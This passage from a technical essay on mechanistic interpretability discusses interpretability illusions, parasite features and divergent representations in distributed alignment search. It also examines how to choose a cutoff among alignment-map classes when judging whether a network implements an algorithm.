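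Sutter and colleagues treat the result as strong evidence, but not proof, that the plane is unused, because earlier work found that later layers of a language model can take over some of the function of a deleted part. This caveat applies to all such tests. The model may also have finished using the carry before layer 20, in which case the algorithm could still describe its earlier layers. The researchers also accept that the model may store the carry non-linearly somewhere else.

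They could not run this test on the gender rule, since the model never follows that rule and deletion cannot make it stop.

### Does an unused direction make a swap an illusion?

Researchers had argued about this since 2023, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along one direction can combine a disconnected part, which differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly varies between inputs. They call the result an interpretability illusion.

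Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. The input $x$ becomes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (always 0), and the third carries the signal. Suppose we swap the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the source's output, although the swap left the third neuron unchanged.

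They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where earlier work had mapped the parts of the model involved. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names at each of two places in layer 8. One was the MLP, the layer's feed-forward part, which earlier work had found to contribute little. The other was the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs. They also removed each direction's null-space part, which the next weight matrix ignores, and swapped activations along what remained.

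| Swapped part | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation had almost no effect, while replacing one direction within it cut the preference nearly in half. Most of that effect depended on the null-space part, which cannot affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept almost all its effect, and further experiments supported its role in the computation. Makelov and colleagues concluded that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to illusions.

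DAS's developers disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, made three main objections:

- **Null-space parts are normal.** Inputs produce hidden states that vary in all sorts of directions, and nothing forces this variation to avoid directions that the next layer ignores. Wu and colleagues regard the effect as a fact about distributed representations, which interpretability methods should be able to find.
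- **The MLP result is a failed search.** GPT-2 Small solves 91.6% of the prompts, so an IIA of 4.2% means that DAS found no relevant structure. They also distrust the other measure. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half the preference without changing any answer.
- **One experiment used no held-out data.** In a test on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction probably won't generalise to other facts.

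Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by pointing out that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal. Three parts that each removed half of the preference would together flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the null-space test would reject the good direction in the copying network, which is the third neuron's. They removed its null-space part, swapped along the remainder, and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they didn't rescale the remainder to unit length, as a swap of a subspace requires. With the rescaled remainder, $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, the output is exactly 5 and the good direction passes. The illusory direction has the same rescaled remainder, so it passes too. The test can't separate the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's broader point that a null-space part is a poor reason to reject a direction.

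Sutter and colleagues treat the 2023 illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite feature's discriminative direction need not be in any null space, and the model may use it for something else. Its steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, as verb number is whenever the subject is plural. They also found parasite features in the residual stream, so working there offers less protection than the earlier results suggested.

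For the gender rule, this avoids the main objection in the reply, because gender and verb number are different concepts in English. The objection still partly applies to addition, because the carry and a change of ten in the answer belong to the same calculation. A critic could say that the map has found two real parts of that calculation. The case for a parasite therefore depends on the other step sizes, the plot of the plane and the deletion test together.

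### Hidden states that no input produces

Another approach is to check whether the network could have produced the hidden state after a swap itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a state divergent if it falls outside the natural range for the class that the swap is meant to produce. Swaps can easily cause divergence. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, a source at $(r, 0)$ and a base at $(0, r)$ combine to $(r, r)$, which is about $1.4r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. They found divergence in all three of the common methods they tested, including Boundless DAS.

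Divergence can be harmless, as when a later layer depends only on whether a number is positive and the number changes from 2 to 3. It is pernicious when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. In one of their constructed networks, adding the average difference between two classes to a state of class B makes the network output A. For one of the two B states, that output depends entirely on a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The output matches the researcher's prediction, but it is weak evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

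A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same edited state gives class A in one context but a third class, C, in another, where natural states would not give C. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence outside the null space and testing swaps in several contexts.

They also tried to reduce divergence during training by adding a loss that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. On a synthetic task with ten classes, using this loss alone cut the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Maps with less divergence tended to score higher when moved to a new set of classes. They warn that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

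Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A swap may be evidence that a subspace can control the output without being evidence that the network normally uses it. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones. According to a follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), this is difficult partly because nobody knows which swaps in a real network succeed for the right reason.

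Parasite features are especially hard to catch by looking for unusual states. After the gender swap, a sentence with a feminine subject may have a hidden state much like that of an ordinary plural subject. Such states are common, though not for this sentence, so a comparison with all natural states could miss the problem. A comparison with natural states for the same subject would be more likely to catch it.

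### A high score near the start of the curve

On a trade-off curve for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, IIA would be low for rotations and jump at rotation+linear maps. That the jump comes so early is not a good reason to trust it more than a jump at a RevNet, because for one-coordinate swaps the 2×2 block is as expressive as the full linear class. The number of coordinates that a block changes is therefore a poor guide to how easily it can mislead.

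Testing on new data does not remove the problem either. In a third task, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant. Overall, the sentiment is" and trained a rotation+linear map to make the subject's topic control the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives never appeared in training, swapping topics made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one, although the adjectives, which should decide the answer, stayed the same.

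The map passed the held-out test because both of its directions are general. The model separates food from entertainment for new nouns as well as old ones, and the steering direction works whatever the sentence is about. A parasite feature can therefore pass such a test without memorising anything.

Swaps between two subjects with the same topic did show a problem. They should have had little effect, but they changed the log odds by about 1.5, a factor of more than four in the odds. The training objective rewarded raising the odds of the shared answer even when the topic stayed the same. Scoring same-value and different-value swaps separately at each point of a curve would reveal such side effects, although a parasite with tighter clusters could pass that check too.

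## Where can a cutoff be defended?

Researchers often need to choose one point on a trade-off curve. Ranking methods in a benchmark requires a single score, and anyone who claims that a network stores a variable at some layer has to say which class of alignment maps they used. A cutoff is a rule for choosing that class. Several rules sound reasonable, but they can choose different classes on the same data.

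### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a researcher tests one algorithm in a layer of 16 neurons. The network solves its task perfectly, and a block of neurons that doesn't affect the output has an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.50. A trainable orthogonal map precedes each RevNet, so each class of alignment maps contains the one before it. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Map class | Trained IIA | Untrained IIA | Gap |
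|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Orthogonal | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 1-layer RevNet | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 4-layer RevNet | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A researcher who picks the class with the highest trained score chooses the four-layer RevNet. Picking the simplest class above 0.90 gives the one-layer RevNet, and picking the class with the largest gap gives the orthogonal map.

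Choosing the alignment map class with the highest interchange intervention accuracy is the easiest rule to reject, because it favours the most expressive class regardless of what the network computes. Here the four-layer RevNet scores almost as high on a network with random weights as on a trained one.

### A minimum score

A threshold is easier to defend because the researcher decides how well the algorithm must fit and then takes the simplest map that fits that well. But the choice of 0.90 is arbitrary. A threshold of 0.80 would select the orthogonal map, and 0.95 would select the four-layer RevNet.

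The selected class also depends on how IIA is scaled. If we rescale it so that an inert block scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the last three classes score 0.62, 0.86 and 0.98, and a threshold of 0.90 selects the four-layer RevNet. Sampling noise can change the choice too, since with 100 independent test interventions, a map whose true IIA is 0.93 would have a measured IIA below 0.90 about one time in ten.

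More seriously, the rule gives an answer even for the untrained network, where the four-layer RevNet passes with a score of 0.98. A researcher could require the untrained score to stay below the threshold. That leaves the one-layer RevNet at a threshold of 0.90 and no class at 0.95.

### The bend in the curve

Another rule sets the cutoff at the class after which extra expressivity adds little IIA. If a network stores a variable in some definite form, IIA should rise steeply until the map class can express that form, and slowly afterwards. To find the cutoff, we compute the slope between neighbouring classes and choose the class where the slope falls most.

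To compute a slope, we need distances between the four classes. We could space them equally, by their number of free parameters, or by the logarithm of one plus that number. The parameter counts are 0, 120, 680 and 2,360 if the inner networks of each RevNet have 16 hidden units. The table gives the slope of the trained curve in percentage points.

| Horizontal axis | Identity to orthogonal | Orthogonal to 1-layer | 1-layer to 4-layer | Sharpest bend |
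|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 29 per step | 12 per step | 6 per step | orthogonal |
| Parameters | 24 per 100 | 2.1 per 100 | 0.4 per 100 | orthogonal |
| Logarithm of parameters | 14 per tenfold increase | 16 per tenfold increase | 11 per tenfold increase | 1-layer RevNet |

On the logarithmic axis, the curve gets steeper at the orthogonal class, so the bend moves to the one-layer RevNet even though the scores are the same. Spacing the classes in proportion to their gains would make the curve a straight line. Anyone who uses the bend to place a cutoff therefore has to defend the choice of axis.

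### The largest gap

Subtracting the untrained score removes what the map can achieve on random weights, much as selectivity removes what a probe can memorise. But IIA cannot exceed 1, and the four-layer RevNet scores 0.98 on the untrained copy, so its gap can never be more than 0.02. The rule would choose a simpler class even if the trained network used a code that only a four-layer RevNet could undo.

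We can correct for this by dividing the gap by the room that was left for it:

$$\frac{\text{trained} - \text{untrained}}{1 - \text{untrained}}.$$

The four classes then score 0.04, 0.60, 0.77 and 0.50, with the one-layer RevNet highest. The plain gap and the corrected gap are therefore largest for different classes, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either measure. Neither shows whether the trained network uses this particular algorithm, since a false algorithm can also produce a wide gap.

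### The shortest description

Description length avoids some of this arbitrariness, because it measures the map and its errors in the same unit, the bit. A standard approximation charges $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for each of the map's $k$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of interventions. Correcting the errors of a map with IIA $a$ on a task with two answers costs $H(a)$ bits per intervention. The total is

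$$L = \frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + n\,H(a), \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

The next table gives $L$ in kilobits for the trained network, assuming that IIA stays the same as the data grow.

| Interventions | Identity | Orthogonal | 1-layer RevNet | 4-layer RevNet | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 11.8 | identity |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 16.5 | orthogonal |
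| 30,000 | 30.0 | 21.9 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 1-layer RevNet |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 27.7 | 4-layer RevNet |

Each class of map has the shortest description at some number of interventions $n$. The bits needed to describe a map grow only with the logarithm of $n$, while the bits saved through fewer errors grow in proportion to $n$. With enough data, the most accurate map therefore always has the shortest description, however many parameters it has. For the same reason, the four-layer RevNet also has the shortest description on the untrained copy at 100,000 interventions, with 33.7 kilobits against 93.8 for the one-layer RevNet. A researcher could fix $n$ in advance, but the choice of $n$ would then serve as the cutoff.

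### Fixing the class in advance

Most published work fixes the class of alignment maps before the experiment by running DAS with orthogonal maps, usually without calling this a cutoff. Even if the theory behind it is wrong, this choice prevents researchers from widening the class until a favourite algorithm fits.

The theory is usually that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes one argument for this from neuroscience. If a linear function can read some information from a group of neurons, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. But some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, and others think they may be unnecessarily restrictive.

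Geiger and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable. This is weaker support for the linear theory than it sounds, because the language model studies they list all rely on the assumption that a linear transformation can identify the relevant structure if it exists, and a search limited to linear maps cannot find a counterexample. The onion representations in small recurrent networks show that this assumption can fail.

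The theory is also not specific enough to set a cutoff. "Linear" might mean rotations or all invertible linear maps, and for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B that difference determined whether the search succeeded. Even after choosing a class, the researcher needs a standard for judging scores, such as the 0.81 that the orthogonal map gets in the hypothetical example.

A theory of the task could narrow the search further. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 workshop position paper by Salhan and Voudouris, proposes restricting alignment maps to subspaces consistent with the rules that linguists have described. One example is a Turkish sound rule that changes the "n" of "sen" to the "ng" sound before "g" but not before "d". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, turning the feature off should leave a plain "n"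 before "g", and turning it on should produce "ng" before "d". The paper also proposes testing whether the feature is necessary and sufficient, and measuring how localised it is.

This proposal would have excluded the rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, because no description of English contains it. It would not help with the carry, which is part of the ordinary method of addition. A grammatical rule also specifies what should change in the output, but not whether a model stores the rule along a line, on a curve or across many neurons. So I think the proposal limits the algorithms that researchers test more than the maps they use to test them.

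Researchers could also limit how much a map may stretch the hidden state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that never lengthen a vector. However, if we applied this limit to both an invertible linear map and its inverse, only orthogonal maps would remain.

### Generalisation in place of simplicity

The rules so far treat expressivity as a drawback. Another approach is to choose the widest class whose maps keep working under strong held-out tests. The argument for this is that a flexible map is harmless if it captures real structure, and a narrow class may miss a non-linear code.

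Suppose the researcher tests the four classes on new entities and joint swaps unseen in the search, and the scores on the trained network are 0.52, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.62. If passing means losing at most five points from the ordinary held-out score, the rule selects the one-layer RevNet. But the five-point limit is itself a threshold, and the four-layer RevNet may fail only because it had too little data to learn a general rule. With more data, it might pass even on a network that doesn't use the algorithm, as RevNets did with new objects in hierarchical equality. At the low-expressivity end of the curve, parasite features pass tests on new words with a map barely more expressive than a rotation.

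Geiger and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds for emphasising generalisation. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted re-descriptions, and they are inclined to accept implementation under any class, including unrestricted ones. They reason that a successful map lets a researcher control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, which is what one wants from a causal explanation of a single, fully specified behaviour.

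They illustrate the cost of this view with two circuits for hierarchical equality:

- The ordinary circuit is the algorithm with both equality relations, here called $L$ for the left pair and $R$ for the right.
- The odd circuit computes $L$, but it also computes the final answer $Z$ directly from all four inputs and outputs $Z$. Nothing downstream uses $L$.

In the odd circuit, we can still recover $R$, because $L$ equals $Z$ exactly when the right pair matches. If we re-describe $(L, Z)$ as $(L, R)$, the odd circuit responds to interventions just as the ordinary one does. The interventions are strange, however, because setting $L$ to True requires fixing $L$ and also rewiring $Z$ so that it depends only on the last two inputs.

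Geiger and colleagues accept that, relative to a wide enough class of maps, the odd circuit implements the ordinary algorithm. They think many people would deny this because of their sense of what makes a good explanation. Researchers almost never want to explain just one fixed set of inputs and outputs. They want to know what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task that nobody has defined exactly. For those purposes, the map has to use parts that are native to how the system works. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which linear maps alone helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ markedly between systems and tasks.

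Sutter and colleagues (2025) draw a harsher conclusion from the same theorem. They argue that causal abstraction is vacuous without assumptions about how networks encode information, and that there is no known principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They also say that generalisation should play a crucial role, so the two groups are closer in practice than their wording suggests. They disagree mostly about how strong a claim the word "implements" should express.

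Sutter's group found that multi-layer RevNets came close to 100% for both equality algorithms, so we can't count on spurious maps being too hard to learn. Geiger and colleagues report that the group found the required interventions strikingly hard to identify, and that even multi-layer RevNets could not learn them, but this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object.

Prediction is also a stricter test than held-out IIA, because it concerns what the network does without edits. The gender rule predicts "are" after "the woman", and the topic rule predicts that the model will call every food review negative. Both predictions are false, so they expose these parasites where swaps did not. Prediction would not expose the carry, because the algorithm with a carry and the model both give correct sums.

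### Which freedom matters?

The re-description that links the two circuits is a change of coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, asked which changes of coordinates preserve every algorithm built on a given set of blocks. For an algorithm to be preserved, each high-level variable must still depend on a single block, and overwriting that block with a constant must still set the variable.

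They prove that the largest class with this guarantee consists of the maps that apply any invertible function within each block and then reorder the coordinates. The researcher must also track which coordinates belong to which variable. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one algorithm, though it may leave a particular one intact.

Their counterexample has two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in its own block. Let the new coordinates be $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. To set $x_1$ to 0, we must now copy $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the value we write depends on the input and the intervention is no longer a simple overwrite. Re-describing $(L, Z)$ as $(L, R)$ mixes two blocks in the same way.

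For trade-off curves, the result has a useful consequence. Take an alignment map with two blocks, $\phi(h) = (u, v)$, and apply any invertible functions $D$ and $E$ inside them, so that the new map is $\phi'(h) = (D(u), E(v))$. Swapping the first block under $\phi'$ gives $(D(u_s), E(v_b))$. When we invert the map, $D$ and $E$ cancel and leave

$$\phi^{-1}(u_s, v_b),$$

which is exactly the state that the original map would have produced. A RevNet of any depth inside a block therefore changes no IIA score. Only the freedom to mix swapped coordinates with unswapped ones can raise the score, and a cutoff in layers or parameters counts both kinds together. For a one-coordinate linear swap, the maximum amplification $|p||q|$ measures some of the freedom that matters.

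The theorem cannot serve as a cutoff by itself, because it starts from an abstraction the researcher has already accepted. A parasite feature keeps its apparent meaning under changes within blocks, just as a real variable does. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues moved interventions between independently trained autoencoders and approximately preserved their effects. Repeating this with several separately trained copies of a language model would test whether a block is specific to one training run, though a parasite could recur in every copy if they all learn the same two directions.

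### Publishing the curve without a cutoff

A researcher can also decline to choose a cutoff, publish the score for every class alongside its untrained counterpart, and let readers apply their own standard. A single number would hide a debatable choice. With the full example above, readers could see that the four-layer score is not very informative and that the middle two classes are the ones in dispute.

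A researcher who reports the whole curve still has to decide which classes to include and where to stop, and the paper's abstract will probably quote one of the scores. A benchmark can rank two methods by their whole curves only if one is at least as good as the other at every class.

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues advised deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to think a feature is linear may restrict the map to linear functions, while others may have to investigate some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between expressivity and identifiability, which is how well the results single out one explanation. They advise using richer maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check rigorously for parasites. That seems sensible to me, but researchers would then have to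 justify their checks instead of their choice of map class, and they have no agreed list of checks either.

### Locating a variable

The standard a cutoff must meet depends on the claim it is meant to support. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need. Observing a model supports only claims about association, while intervening on it supports claims about cause and effect, though not necessarily predictions of what the model will do.

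Locating a variable means claiming that editing particular coordinates, at a particular layer and token position, changes the output as if the variable had changed. Interchange intervention accuracy has to be higher there than elsewhere, so a class of alignment maps is too expressive for this purpose if accuracy is equally high at every location. For the equality algorithms on the trained hierarchical equality network, this criterion rules out the ten-layer RevNet but not orthogonal maps.

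This cutoff is justified because it follows from the purpose of the search. In the hypothetical example, it keeps both middle classes and excludes the four-layer RevNet if that class also scores 0.99 at every other layer. The researcher can then say where the variable can be found with a map of a given class. A low score elsewhere shows only that maps of that class failed there.

### Comparing layers

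A comparison between layers mainly requires using the same map class, intervention size and search for each layer. If one layer's curve is higher than another's at every class by more than the noise, no cutoff is necessary, because any cutoff gives the same ranking.

Trade-off curves can cross, however. Suppose layer 1 scores 0.81 with orthogonal maps and 0.93 with one-layer RevNets, while layer 3 scores 0.70 and 0.97. Layer 1 ranks first if the cutoff is at orthogonal maps, but layer 3 ranks first if it is at one-layer RevNets. The researcher can then defend only statements about each class of maps, such as "orthogonal maps give higher accuracy in layer 1 than in layer 3".

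In a feed-forward network, comparing layers 1 and 3 tests how each layer encodes information, because layer 3 is computed from layer 1 and cannot contain information about the input that layer 1 lacks. The result also depends partly on the layers after the swap, which may be easier to steer from one layer than from another.

### Claiming that a network implements an algorithm

No cutoff alone can support the claim that a network implements an algorithm. In the minimal sense of "implements" that Geiger and colleagues accept, the claim needs no cutoff, and under the theorem's assumptions it is true of every algorithm that solves the task. If "implements" means that the network normally uses the algorithm to compute its answers, high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is not enough even when the alignment map is a rotation, because rotations can also combine unrelated directions.

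Strictly, a network that departs from an algorithm on a few inputs, and so scores below 100%, implements a slightly different algorithm with those exceptions built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if it predicts better or if the larger system treats the exceptions as errors. A threshold of 0.90 would need such an argument for the remaining 10%.

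They also give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition suggests a test that no published trade-off curve seems to include. Suppose a network sometimes answers incorrectly because it has stored the wrong value for "the left pair matches". If a map has found the stored value, using those inputs as sources should transfer the mistake, and IIA on them should be low. A map that instead computes the left relation from the hidden state would transfer the correct value, and its IIA would stay high.

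A high IIA on source inputs that the network gets wrong would count against the map. This test needs unfiltered inputs on which the network makes enough errors, and it fails if all of those errors arise after the layer in question.
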